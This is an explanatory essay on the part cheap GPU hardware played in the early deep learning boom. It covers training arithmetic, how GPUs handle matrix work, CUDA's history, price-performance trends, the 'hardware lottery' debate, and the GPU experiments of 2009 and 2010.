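# The role of cheap computing hardware in the early deep learning boom

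## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer fits a neural network with several layers to a large collection of examples. Between about 2009 and 2013, it went from a marginal approach in machine learning to a central one. In the same years, researchers began to train their networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that draw the images in video games by doing many simple calculations at once. Many accounts therefore treat cheap computing power, or compute, as a main cause of the boom. Others put more weight on large datasets or better methods.

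The timing of the boom needs explaining because its central methods were old. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) popularised backpropagation, the procedure that still trains nearly all neural networks. In June 1996 banks in the United States began using a neural network to read cheques, and according to *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), it went on to read millions a day. Interest declined anyway. Hinton later told students in the University of Toronto's *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* course that by the late 1990s most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a 2008 Princeton course on artificial intelligence that left its writer thinking neural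 networks were a backwater, four years before they were winning competitions.

Most of the later dates in this outline come from that article and *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history from the Computer History Museum.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularise backpropagation |
| 1989 | Yann LeCun's group has LeNet-1, a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits |
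| 1996 | American banks begin using a convolutional network to read cheques |
| 2006 | Nvidia announces CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs to do work other than graphics |
| 2009 | Fei-Fei Li's group completes ImageNet, a set of 14 million labelled images; Hinton's group trains a speech network with CUDA |
| 2011 | DanNet, a convolutional network trained on GPUs, wins four image-recognition contests |
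| 2012 | AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on two GPUs, wins the ImageNet competition |

### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a large formula made of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed curve. If y_i is the output of unit i and w_ji is the weight on its connection to unit j, then unit j computes

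x_j = Σ y_i w_ji, and then y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_j)).

The units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Layers between the input and the output are called "hidden" because the task does not specify what their units should compute. A deep network has several hidden layers. The network stores what it learns in its weights.

Training begins with small random weights. The computer runs an example forward through the layers and compares the output with the desired answer. Rumelhart and colleagues measured the error, E, as half the sum of the squared differences. Backpropagation then goes through the layers in reverse, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a slight change in each weight would change E. The computer moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers E. The size of the step is a hyperparameter, a setting that the researcher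 chooses rather than learning it from the data. A training run is one complete fitting of the weights to the data.

Most of this work is matrix multiplication. The weights between two layers form a grid, or matrix, with a row for each receiving unit, and multiplying the grid by the list of incoming numbers gives every unit's total. The backward pass multiplies by the same grids with rows and columns swapped. Evaluating the curves adds little work. If 1,000 units feed 1,000 others, the computer evaluates 1,000 curves but performs a million multiplications. Those multiplications do not depend on one another, so a machine with many small processors can do them at the same time. Rumelhart and colleagues remarked in 1986 that their method would suit parallel hardware.

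A convolutional network adapts this scheme to images. Each unit takes input from a small patch of the picture, and units at different positions share the same weights, so a detector for an edge or a corner works anywhere in the picture. Further layers average neighbouring outputs, which makes exact positions matter less. LeNet-5, the digit reader in the 1998 paper, has six such detectors in its first layer. Together they have 156 weights but make 122,304 connections, because the network applies each detector at 784 positions. The whole network has 345,308 connections and only about 60,000 separate weights. Sharing weights reduces the number of values the network must learn from data, but it does not reduce the arithmetic in the same proportion, because every connection still needs a multiplication.

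### Counting the arithmetic of a training run

Researchers count computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or one multiplication, and rate hardware by the number it performs per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a simple rule for the total. A forward pass costs about two FLOP per connection, one to multiply and one to add. The backward pass costs about twice as much again, because the computer must work out how the error depends on the layer's weights and also on its inputs. Hence

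training FLOP ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × examples × passes over the data.

One of the networks in the 1986 paper learned to recognise whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical. It had 17 weights, counting the constant term for each unit, and needed 1,425 passes over the 64 possible rows. By the rule, that comes to about 9 million FLOP (2 × 17 × 3 × 64 × 1,425). LeNet-5 made 20 passes over 60,000 images of digits, which comes to about 2.5 trillion FLOP (2 × 345,308 × 3 × 60,000 × 20), some 270,000 times as much.

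LeCun and colleagues reported that the LeNet-5 run took two to three days on a single 200 MHz processor, which works out at 10 to 14 million FLOP/s. Epoch AI puts the average peak of the GPUs in papers from 2012 at about 1.6 trillion FLOP/s and suggests assuming that a network of this kind uses 40 per cent of the peak. At that rate, the arithmetic of LeNet-5 would take four seconds. The real time would be longer because such a small network would leave much of the card idle, but the comparison gives an idea of how much hardware changed in fourteen years. All such totals are approximate, and even the entries marked "confident" in Epoch AI's *Estimation* may be off by a factor of three either way.

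The terms in the rule multiply, and they tend to grow together. LeCun and colleagues observed that larger networks need larger training sets. A network with ten times the connections, trained on ten times the examples, needs a hundred times the FLOP. A researcher who obtains more data therefore also needs more compute to use it.

The rule gives the cost of one training run, but research takes many. LeCun's group trained several versions of LeNet-5, and before it LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and a range of competing classifiers. The compute used for experiments, including failed ones, is called research compute, and it can matter as much as the cost of the published run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) therefore counts hardware, energy and staff for experiments as well as for final training runs.

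### Three routes from cheap compute to progress

Suppose price-performance, the FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys, rises tenfold. A laboratory with a fixed budget can then make one run ten times larger, or ten runs of the same size as before. Alternatively, ten laboratories can each afford a run that only one could afford before. Cheap compute could have caused the boom in any of these three ways, and testing each one requires different evidence.

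Larger runs matter if some results appear only above a certain size. LeNet-5 is a small example. LeCun and colleagues wrote that in 1989 a network that complex would have needed several weeks of training and more data than anyone had, and "was therefore not even considered". Training for several weeks was possible, but the slow machine made the experiment unattractive, and a lack of data would have spoiled it anyway.

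More trials matter if nobody can tell in advance which design will work. Hsu recounts that Alex Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining AlexNet. On a machine that took a year for each training run, he would have finished only the first attempt in that time.

Wider participation matters if the people with the right ideas don't have large budgets. Krizhevsky was a graduate student, and the computer was in a bedroom at his parents' house. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* warns that participation may narrow as innovations needing large-scale training become inaccessible to all but the best-funded organisations.

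### The case for data and methods

The rival view is that faster hardware was not enough without a large collection of images. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, compared with 60,000 in LeNet-5, but otherwise differed little in design. Understanding AI acknowledges that no chip of the early 1990s could have trained AlexNet. But it argues that even with a big enough supercomputer, LeCun would not have had enough images, because collecting them would have been hugely expensive before web search and online crowdsourcing.

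The 1998 experiments give some support to the rival view at small scale. An ordinary network with one hidden layer of 300 units misread 4.7 per cent of the test digits. Enlarging the layer to 1,000 units, which more than triples the arithmetic, reduced this only to 4.5 per cent. LeNet-5 misread 0.95 per cent with fewer than half the connections of that larger network, so on this task improving the design reduced errors far more than enlarging the network did.

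Hooker (2020), by contrast, argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that most of the algorithmic parts of deep learning had been available for decades, and that the long gap before they succeeded was in large part due to hardware that handled matrix multiplication badly. Hinton has blamed several things. In the Toronto course he said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo attribute larger figures to him, with computers millions of times too slow and datasets thousands of times too small. In the slides he also says that researchers had set the starting weights badly and used the wrong kind of activation function. His figure for speed differs by a factor of a thousand between the two accounts, so these numbers are impressions. The larger shortfall in speed also doesn't make speed the more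 important cause, since a network fails if it lacks either enough speed or enough data.

LeCun and colleagues credited the progress of the 1990s to low-cost machines with fast arithmetic, large databases and powerful learning techniques. Historians now give nearly the same list for 2012, so the list alone does not explain why the boom began then. The two periods differed in how much of each was available, and it is still an open question which shortage had limited the usefulness of the other two.

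### Cheap compute and powerful compute

A machine is powerful if it performs many FLOP/s and cheap if it performs many FLOP/s per dollar. Machines are often both, but power and low price have different consequences. A rich laboratory can buy powerful machines even when computing is expensive, so a fall in price changes the course of research only if it changes who does the work, what they are willing to attempt or how often they can try.

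In the 1980s, money could not buy enough computing power for neural networks. People tried running them on the Connection Machine, a highly parallel supercomputer built by Thinking Machines, but a speaker recalling the company's history on Web of Stories says it was still "thousands of times too slow". Purpose-built neural network chips followed, and Hooker blames their failure on the cost of custom silicon and the lack of a consumer market to pay for it. For that period, it is hard to separate the complaint that computing power was too expensive from the complaint that there was too little of it.

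By 2012, a sufficiently wealthy organisation could get a great deal of computing power without GPUs. Google researchers trained a network that year on 16,000 conventional processor cores, which Krizhevsky could not have afforded. The case that low prices had a causal role of their own is strongest for these later years, when the power existed but most researchers could not afford it.

Falling computer prices may also have contributed to the 1986 revival, although the networks involved were tiny. According to an article on Serious Science, speed per dollar rose 10,000-fold between the 1960s and the 1980s, which allowed the first experiments with backpropagation on fairly cheap desktop computers.

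### A claim about what did not happen

The claim that cheap hardware caused the boom is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what would have happened if some fact had been different. It therefore has to specify the alternative. A world in which nobody could program a GPU for general work differs from one in which the same chips cost ten times as much, and the second would leave Google's options largely intact. The claim also needs a measure of how much the hardware mattered. Hsu writes that neural networks, large datasets and GPUs each "needed the other". If so, dividing the credit into percentages makes no sense, but one can still ask how many years later the boom would have come.

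In a laboratory, a researcher tests such a claim by repeating the experiment with one thing changed. LeCun's group added 540,000 distorted copies of the digits to the training set, kept the length of training the same, and saw the error of LeNet-5 fall from 0.95 to 0.8 per cent. Almost nothing else was different, so the more varied data caused the improvement. The history of a field can't be rerun this way, and between 1990 and 2012 hardware, datasets and methods all improved together. Hooker concedes that her own thesis faces this difficulty, because it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

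Some episodes come close to an experiment. DanNet used convolutional networks and GPUs in 2011, but on smaller datasets, and by Hsu's account its victories did not change the field of computer vision. The ImageNet competitions of 2010 and 2011 had the data, but older methods won them with only slight gains. These cases suggest that neither GPUs nor ImageNet was enough alone. Settling the matter would require a case with the same data and methods but without cheap hardware, and neither of these provides one. Google's 16,000-core cluster is only a partial substitute, because a graduate student could not have paid for it.

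## Why graphics cards made arithmetic cheap

Graduate students could afford graphics cards because people who played video games had already paid for the chips' development. According to Hooker, developing a new generation of chips costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. If a company spent $50 million designing a chip for 1,000 laboratories, each laboratory would have to pay $50,000 for the design alone. If five million players bought the chip instead, the design would add $10 to the price of each card.

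Games also needed chips that could run the same short calculation on many different numbers, because a game redraws the screen many times a second and computes the colour of each pixel this way. *Close to the metal* (Rella, 2023) traces how this market turned GPUs from expensive chips with fixed functions into cheap, programmable parallel computers. *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005) reports that a high-end card cost $200 to $500 by 2005. Manufacturers released new cards often, and these ran programs written for the old ones.

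Scientific computing was a sideline for Nvidia. According to its *FY2008 Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2008), the company sold GeForce cards to consumers and had just entered high-performance computing with its Tesla product line, which it included in its professional graphics segment. It credited "mass market economies-of-scale" for its range of products, and its new professional desktop cards used the same architecture as its gaming cards. When Nvidia launched the GeForce GTX 280 in 2008, its results announcement, reposted by TechPowerUp, promoted the card's 240 cores as a source of 50 per cent more gaming performance.

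### How a GPU multiplies matrices

Stanford researchers used the GTX 280 graphics card for one of the first large neural networks trained on a GPU. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) describes the card's layout of 240 cores in 30 groups of eight, called multiprocessors. The cores in each multiprocessor share 16 kilobytes of very fast memory, and all the cores can reach 1 gigabyte of slower "global" memory. Compared with a central processing unit (CPU), a computer's main processor, the chip devotes a far larger share of its transistors to arithmetic and a far smaller share to storing recent data and controlling what runs next.

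To multiply a matrix A by a matrix B, a computer fills in a grid of results, C. The entry in row i and column j is

c_ij = a_i1 b_1j + a_i2 b_2j + … + a_in b_nj.

In a neural network, matrix A can hold a layer's weights and matrix B a batch of examples, one per column. If both measure 1,000 by 1,000, their product C has a million entries, each needing about 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions, or about 2 billion FLOP in total. Because no entry depends on any other, the programmer writes a short program that computes one entry and tells the card to run a copy, called a thread, for each of the million. The card gives each block of threads to a multiprocessor, which works on another block when one is waiting for data.

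The difficulty is reading numbers from memory fast enough. If every thread fetched its own row and column from global memory, the card would read 2 billion numbers, or 8 gigabytes at four bytes each. Global memory supplies about 100 gigabytes a second, so the reading would take 80 milliseconds. A better program has each block compute a 16-by-16 square of C. The block copies matching squares of A and B into shared memory, uses every number 16 times, and then fetches the next pair of squares. This cuts the reading to half a gigabyte, or about 5 milliseconds. To reach that speed, neighbouring threads must read neighbouring addresses, so that the card can combine their requests into one. Programs that read scattered addresses lose much of the benefit.

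### Moving data on and off the card

Data must also move between the computer's main memory and the card. Raina and colleagues reported that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, with only 0.5 per cent of that time used for computing and the rest for transfers. Their percentage looks too low, because 2 billion FLOP in a tenth of a millisecond is 20 trillion FLOP/s, more than ten times the average peak that Epoch AI gives for GPUs in papers from 2012. At that 2012 peak, the arithmetic would take a little over 1 millisecond, or about 6 per cent of the total. Either way, a researcher who sent each multiplication to the card separately would have wasted most of its computing power.

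By the same paper's estimate, sending the inputs for 25 multiplications together and collecting the results together raises the share of time spent computing to as much as 25 per cent. Training a neural network reuses the same weights, so the time spent on transfers can be cut much further. Raina's group kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples in occasional large batches. The GTX 280's gigabyte of memory could hold 250 million four-byte numbers, enough for the 100 million weights they wanted.

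This arrangement favours large networks. Steinkraus and colleagues calculated that in a network with N hidden units, each input number sent to the card leads to about 3N multiplications and additions during training. With the slow connection of a 2005 computer, a network needed at least 300 hidden units before transfers stopped limiting the card's speed. The card's memory also limited how large a network could be. AlexNet's designers split their network between two GPUs because it would not fit on one.

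### Neural networks disguised as graphics

Before CUDA, researchers had to express their calculations as drawing operations for the card to run them. In *GPU implementation of neural networks*, Oh and Jung (2004) used a network to classify whether the centre of an 11-by-11 image patch belonged to a piece of text. They stored the weights as one texture, an image of the kind that games wrap around objects, and the image patches as another. They then had the card draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. To colour the pixel in row i and column j, the card ran a small program called a pixel shader, which multiplied row i of the first texture by column j of the second and added up the products. The resulting image was the product of the two matrices. Drawing another rectangle applied the activation function to every unit.

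On an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, Oh and Jung's GPU version ran about 20 times as fast as the CPU version. Creating the textures took almost 90% of the GPU's time, and the multiplication only about 5%. Their method sped up running a trained network, but not training it.

Training was harder to express as drawing operations. Steinkraus and colleagues, who had filed for a patent on the idea in December 2003, needed about twenty shaders for the forward and backward passes of a network with one hidden layer. A shader working on one pixel could not read the results for its neighbours, so even adding up a row of numbers took several rounds of drawing. With 1,000 hidden units, an ATI card trained seven times as fast as their basic CPU program, but it stored numbers in only 24 bits, which was too coarse for the small changes that training makes to weights. The resulting network made about twice as many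 errors. An Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra had enough precision and was 3.3 times as fast as the CPU program.

Much of that gain was available without a GPU. When the same group ran the training on the CPU with Intel's mathematical library, it went 2.2 times as fast, so the Nvidia card was only 1.5 times as fast as the CPU with the library. With 200 hidden units, the CPU with the library was faster than the card. The next year, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) reported a similar result for convolutional networks in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*. They "unrolled" each layer, copying the overlapping patches of an image into a matrix so that one large multiplication applied every detector at every position. A CPU library then made the network 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast, and a GPU made it 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast.

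These gains were small for the work they took. Gauntt's survey (2010) describes a 2004 program that relied on hand-tuned assembly code for the graphics chip. Ciresan et al. (2011), the group behind DanNet, complained that earlier convolutional networks for GPUs were hard-coded to suit the hardware, which made it difficult to try different designs. Yann LeCun recalled in a 2019 talk, quoted by Rella, that people at Microsoft had experimented with GPUs in the mid-2000s "but no one was interested in them".

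### CUDA and its poor reception

Ian Buck, a member of the Microsoft project, was also working on the programming problem. In 2004 he and his colleagues introduced Brook, a language in which the programmer describes a calculation to apply across a stream of data. Brook translated the program into shaders, as KubeDojo's *The Graphics Hack* explains. Buck had moved to Nvidia by the time the 2005 paper appeared.

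Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006 and released the first public development kit, which included a C compiler, in the following fiscal year. Programmers could now write code in terms of threads and blocks, without having to express their calculations as textures and rectangles. ATI launched a competing system, Close to Metal, but AMD, which had bought ATI, later abandoned it for an open standard. CUDA became the usual choice. Keechul Jung, who had implemented neural networks by drawing rectangles in 2004, co-wrote *Neural Network Implementation Using CUDA and OpenMP* (Jang, Park and Jung, 2008).

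CUDA was expensive for Nvidia. A podcast host quoted by Understanding AI says the company was spending "many billions" on a small corner of scientific computing. By the end of 2008 its share price had fallen by 70 per cent. GameSpot's *Nvidia posts $30 million annual loss* (2009) reports that annual revenue dropped from $4.1 billion to $3.4 billion, and a profit of $797.6 million became a loss. CUDA wasn't solely responsible for the decline, since the financial crisis fell in the same year, but scientists weren't buying enough to offset it. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years.

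Hinton, one of the few enthusiasts, told an audience of about a thousand machine learning researchers in 2009 to buy Nvidia cards. He then asked the company for a free one, and it refused. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had hoped CUDA would attract work such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and had not been thinking of neural networks in particular. The cards were cheap and programmable by 2009 because Nvidia had built them for games and then spent heavily on a scientific market that barely existed, not because of demand from deep learning.

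### How quickly prices fell

Epoch AI measured the price-performance of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, combining a list from the Median Group with an academic one. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years on average. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) tracked only the cheapest FLOP/s on sale at each date, adjusted for inflation, and found slower progress.

| Data | Time to double | Time to rise tenfold |
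|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all 470 GPUs | 2.5 years | 8.2 years |
| Epoch AI, 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 2.1 years | 6.9 years |
| Epoch AI, best value in each month | 3.0 years | 9.8 years |
| AI Impacts, launch prices, 2007–2020 | 3.8 years | 12.5 years |
| AI Impacts, prices in shops, 2011–2020 | 5.1 years | 17 years |

These figures use theoretical peak speed, which real programs may fall far short of, and leave out the cost of electricity and the rest of the computer. AI Impacts had essentially one source for shop prices, with no record of how many cards were on sale at each price. Epoch AI discarded cards from before 2006 because manufacturers rarely published comparable speeds for them, so its trend does not cover the cards that Oh and Jung or Steinkraus's group used. Epoch AI also suspects that the faster rate for machine learning cards partly reflects laboratories choosing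 better cards over time.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that the price-performance of CPUs has risen tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940. GPUs did not improve faster than that. The rate for all 470 GPUs implies a gain of about 5.4 times between CUDA's announcement in 2006 and AlexNet in 2012, and the slowest rate in the table implies a gain of 2.3 times. AI Impacts found that the lowest launch price per FLOP/s stayed flat from early 2009 to 2011, while deep learning was taking off.

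Researchers gained much more by switching from ordinary processors to graphics cards than from the steady fall in prices. Adding a GTX 280, which went on sale for $649, to an ordinary dual-core computer let Raina's group train its largest networks about 70 times as fast. AlexNet was trained on two GTX 580s, which launched in 2010 at $499 each, or about $1,000 for the pair. Each laboratory could get most of the gain in a single step once it had suitable software.

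### Neural hardware without a mass market

Engineers tried to build dedicated hardware for neural networks long before the deep learning boom. At Bell Labs, LeCun worked on early chips that multiplied matrices with arrays of resistors (MfgRobots, *AI Pioneer Warns That Today's AI Hardware Focus Is Misguided*). Hooker describes two later designs, an analog neural network chip in 1991 and a processor called HiPNeT-1 in 1998, as promising but short-lived. She argues that two efforts to build large parallel machines, the Connection Machine and Japan's Fifth Generation project, favoured logic programming, which suited neural networks badly.

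Steinkraus and colleagues described what usually went wrong with such projects, several of which one of them had seen or joined. The hardware was expensive, unreliable and poorly documented, and had no libraries. The software ran only a few algorithms, often in an obscure language. Other researchers could not use the results because they did not own the machine. The hardware was obsolete within a few years.

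Specialized chips found it hard to avoid obsolescence because ordinary processors kept getting faster. Hooker estimates that CPUs improved about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, which means they doubled in speed every three years. At that rate, a specialized chip four times as fast as a CPU loses its lead in six years, and developing it may take two or three of those years. Its designers then need more money for a successor than a few laboratories can provide. GPU makers had that money because game players regularly paid for a new generation. CPU competition had also weakened by the time CUDA arrived, because power limits had stopped manufacturers from raising clock speeds as they once had.

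A fast, affordable chip might not have been enough to start a boom in the 1990s, because slow computers were only one of three reasons that LeCun gave in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) for the decline of neural networks in that decade. The other two, as listed in reading notes by singularitykchen (2020), in *[Read Paper] Deep Learning Hardware*, were that few applications justified the cost of a large labelled dataset and that flexible software took great effort to write.

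### The hardware lottery

Hooker says that an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea can fail because just one of the things it needs is missing. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough, and others had to rediscover several of his ideas a century later. In Hooker's account, neural networks lost this lottery for decades, until GPUs arrived through what she calls a "hardware fluke". During those decades, research on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules, benefited from programming languages well suited to logic.

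Her more recent example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and other chips specialised for matrix multiplication. A researcher who tries them today is therefore at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with the networks' accuracy. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that the lottery speeds up work on ideas that fit the hardware but may delay better ones that don't.

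Hooker overstates part of her argument when she writes that on CPUs "it simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers. LeNet-5 had several layers, and LeCun's group trained it on one ordinary processor. She blames the narrow channel between a CPU and its memory, but GPUs have a version of the same problem, as the effort needed to keep the GTX 280 supplied with data shows. CPUs did make large networks impractically slow to train, and that is enough to explain a delay.

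Another objection is to the word "lottery". Beren (2023), in *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture*, argues that successful methods are not arbitrary. He thinks brains and neural networks share basic principles of learning, and each adapts them to its own hardware, whose form follows from physical constraints. Beren admits to stating the case more strongly than he believes it. Even if he is right, his argument is about which ideas eventually succeed. He agrees that a method needs reasonably well-suited hardware to run efficiently, so methods based on good principles could still have been impractical for decades until a suitable chip existed, and the date of the boom could still have depended on the games industry.

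Researchers also have some influence over the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for platforms that are not yet widely available, which would help create a market for those platforms. Buck's move from Brook to Nvidia fits this view better than the idea of a pure fluke. Suitable hardware does not guarantee success. Symbolic AI had its own specialised computers, LISP machines, but according to Rella they failed to catch on, partly because of their performance and partly because investors lost interest.

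GPUs also sped up the main rival of neural networks in the 2000s, the support vector machine, which classifies examples by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between groups. In 2005, Steinkraus's group ruled out using GPUs for it because it needed too much access to memory. Three years later, Catanzaro et al., in *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors*, trained support vector machines 9 to 35 times as fast on a GPU as a standard program did on a CPU. Both methods could therefore run much faster on the same cheap cards, yet support vector machines produced slight gains in the first two ImageNet competitions. A good fit with the hardware can't fully explain why neural networks pulled ahead, since they also had to make better use of the extra arithmetic.

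## How faster training let researchers test larger networks

The most direct way to use more computing power is to train a larger network. Two groups each tried this with a single GTX 280 graphics card. Raina's group at Stanford measured how much faster the card could train a then-popular kind of network. A group at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland, used the card to find out whether an older and simpler kind had failed only for lack of training time.

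### Deep belief networks on one card

Raina and colleagues worked with deep belief networks, which learn from examples without labels. A deep belief network is a stack of two-layer networks called restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine has visible units, which hold the input, and hidden units, which switch on at random. A hidden unit computes its probability of switching on with the same weighted sum and S-shaped curve as a unit in the 1986 networks.

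To train the machine, the computer sets the visible units to an example and picks states for the hidden units. It then uses the same weights in reverse to reconstruct the example, and picks hidden states again from the reconstruction. If x_i is the state of visible unit i and h_j is the state of hidden unit j, the weight between them, w_ij, changes by

Δw_ij = η (⟨x_i h_j⟩ for the examples − ⟨x_i h_j⟩ for the reconstructions),

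where η is the learning rate and the angle brackets stand for an average over a batch. When one machine has finished learning, its hidden units provide the input for the next, so the network grows one layer at a time.

Each training update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so training is hard to split among many computers. A GPU avoids this problem by dividing up the arithmetic within each update while the weights stay on the card.

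Raina's group could determine the size of four recently published deep belief networks, which had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, but the group wanted 100 million. They timed single layers of different sizes on a million examples each.

| Weights in the layer | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
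| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

The group expected the largest layers to need tens of millions of examples. Training on ten million would take two weeks on the CPU and about five hours on the GPU.

The comparison was more careful than many from that period. The CPU program used both cores and the faster of two highly optimised libraries, and the GPU times included moving data to and from the card. But the 72-fold speed-up partly reflects the CPU slowing down on the largest layer. That layer had 45 million weights, about 11 times as many as the layer with 4.2 million, and it took the GPU 9 times as long but the CPU 42 times as long. If the CPU's time had grown in proportion to the number of weights, the speed-up for the largest layer would have been about 19-fold.

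The GPU sped up other designs less. In one, each image patch had its own set of hidden units, and the GPU was only about 10 times as fast because it had to multiply many small matrices instead of a few large ones. This design still let the group train a four-layer network with 96 million weights, at least ten times as large as any published deep belief network. For sparse coding, which describes each image as a combination of a few basic features, the GPU was 5 to 15 times as fast.

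The paper reports running times but not whether the larger networks were better at recognition. The researchers expected them to be, and cited earlier work in which sparse coding behaved differently in large models.

### Why deep networks seemed not to work

Deep belief networks were popular partly because they offered a way around the vanishing gradient problem, a weakness of backpropagation. In a simple chain with one unit per layer, each backward step multiplies the error signal by a weight, w, and by the slope of the activation function, a′(z). If |a′(z) w| is less than 1 at every layer, the signal shrinks exponentially with depth, and the early layers barely learn. Rumelhart's group used an S-shaped activation function whose slope is never more than 1/4, so with weights of 1, at most 1/256 of the signal is left after four layers.

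*Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) illustrates slow learning in early layers using a digit-recognition network with four hidden layers of 30 units each. After 400 passes over the data, the first hidden layer was learning 100 times more slowly than the fourth.

Training each layer separately on unlabelled data, as in a deep belief network, gives the early layers useful weights before backpropagation begins. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, traces the term "deep learning" to the success of this "pre-training" around 2006. Before then, plain deep networks had seemed to work no better than shallow ones.

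A layer that learns slowly may still learn eventually. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues asked whether deep networks trained by backpropagation really failed, "or do they just need more training time?" They expected the test to take weeks or months on an ordinary computer. Computers in a cluster exchanged data too slowly to help, and CPU instructions that handle several numbers at once could make the program at most four times as fast.

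### Five networks and 190 days

The IDSIA group trained its networks on MNIST, using the same 60,000 handwritten digits that LeCun's group had used to train LeNet-5, and tested them on another 10,000. The networks had no convolutional layers and were not pre-trained. The best published error rate at the time was 0.39 per cent, from a convolutional network.

| Units in each hidden layer | Weights (millions) | Hours on the GPU | Test error (%) |
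|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49 |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46 |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41 |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35 |
| nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44 |

In the first four networks, the error fell as the group added layers and made them wider. Depth alone was not enough, since the network with nine hidden layers did worse than the one with four, despite having more weights.

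The group reported that the card ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as the CPU. At that ratio, the best network would have taken 4,580 hours on the CPU, or about 190 days. The true figure may be closer to 180 days, because the card prepared the images only 10 times as fast. Training all five networks took 15 days on the card and would have taken about a year and a half on the CPU. Each run made more than 10^15 weight updates. At six FLOP per update, that is at least 2,400 times as much arithmetic as the LeNet-5 run.

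The experiment showed that plain backpropagation could train a deep network to a record result without pre-training. But a researcher could have learned most of this without a GPU. Networks of up to 12 million weights got below 1 per cent error in less than two hours on the GPU, equivalent to about three days on the CPU. That result would have been enough to show that deep networks could learn. The GPU was much more important for reaching 0.35 per cent error and for comparing several large designs.

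Training time was not these networks' only advantage. The group's activation function has a slope of up to 1.14, compared with 1/4 for the older curve, and in a wide layer the error returns to each unit along many paths. When training begins, with 1,000 units per layer and random weights between −0.05 and 0.05, the error signal changes at each layer by a factor of roughly √1,000 × 0.029 × 1.14, or 1.04, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. Narrow networks with the older curve might have failed even with months of training.

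### Making more data by deforming images

A network with 12 million weights can memorise 60,000 images instead of learning what digits look like. To prevent this, the IDSIA group deformed every training image again before each pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The computer rotated, stretched and sheared the digits, and warped them to imitate small tremors in a writer's hand. It rotated 1s and 7s less than the others because they are easy to confuse. Deforming the whole set took 93 seconds on the CPU alone and 9 seconds when it shared the work with the graphics card.

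The group's later results make it possible to separate the effect of the deformed images from the effect of network size. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reports that small networks with one hidden layer of 800 units misread about 1.8 per cent of the original test digits after training on undeformed images, and about 0.7 per cent after training on deformed ones. For the large networks, Schmidhuber's survey gives error rates of 0.95 per cent with only slight shifts of the images and 0.35 per cent with full deformation.

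| | Little or no deformation | Full deformation |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks | about 1.8% | about 0.7% |
| Large networks | 0.95% | 0.35% |

Enlarging the network roughly halved the error in both columns, while deforming the images cut it by about 60 per cent in both rows. The two gains multiplied, and neither change alone would have produced the record. Averaging the outputs of several networks also helped. Seven small networks, each trained on digits of a different width, together reached an error of 0.43 per cent with fewer than half as many weights in total as the best single network.

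The 2010 paper concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". The age of the methods supports this conclusion, since backpropagation and the idea of deforming images were both decades old. Schmidhuber repeats the argument in his survey, though he had an interest in it as a member of the group. The paper also put the growth in computing power per euro at 100- to 1,000-fold a decade, whereas the long-run CPU trend cited by Epoch AI works out at about 20-fold.

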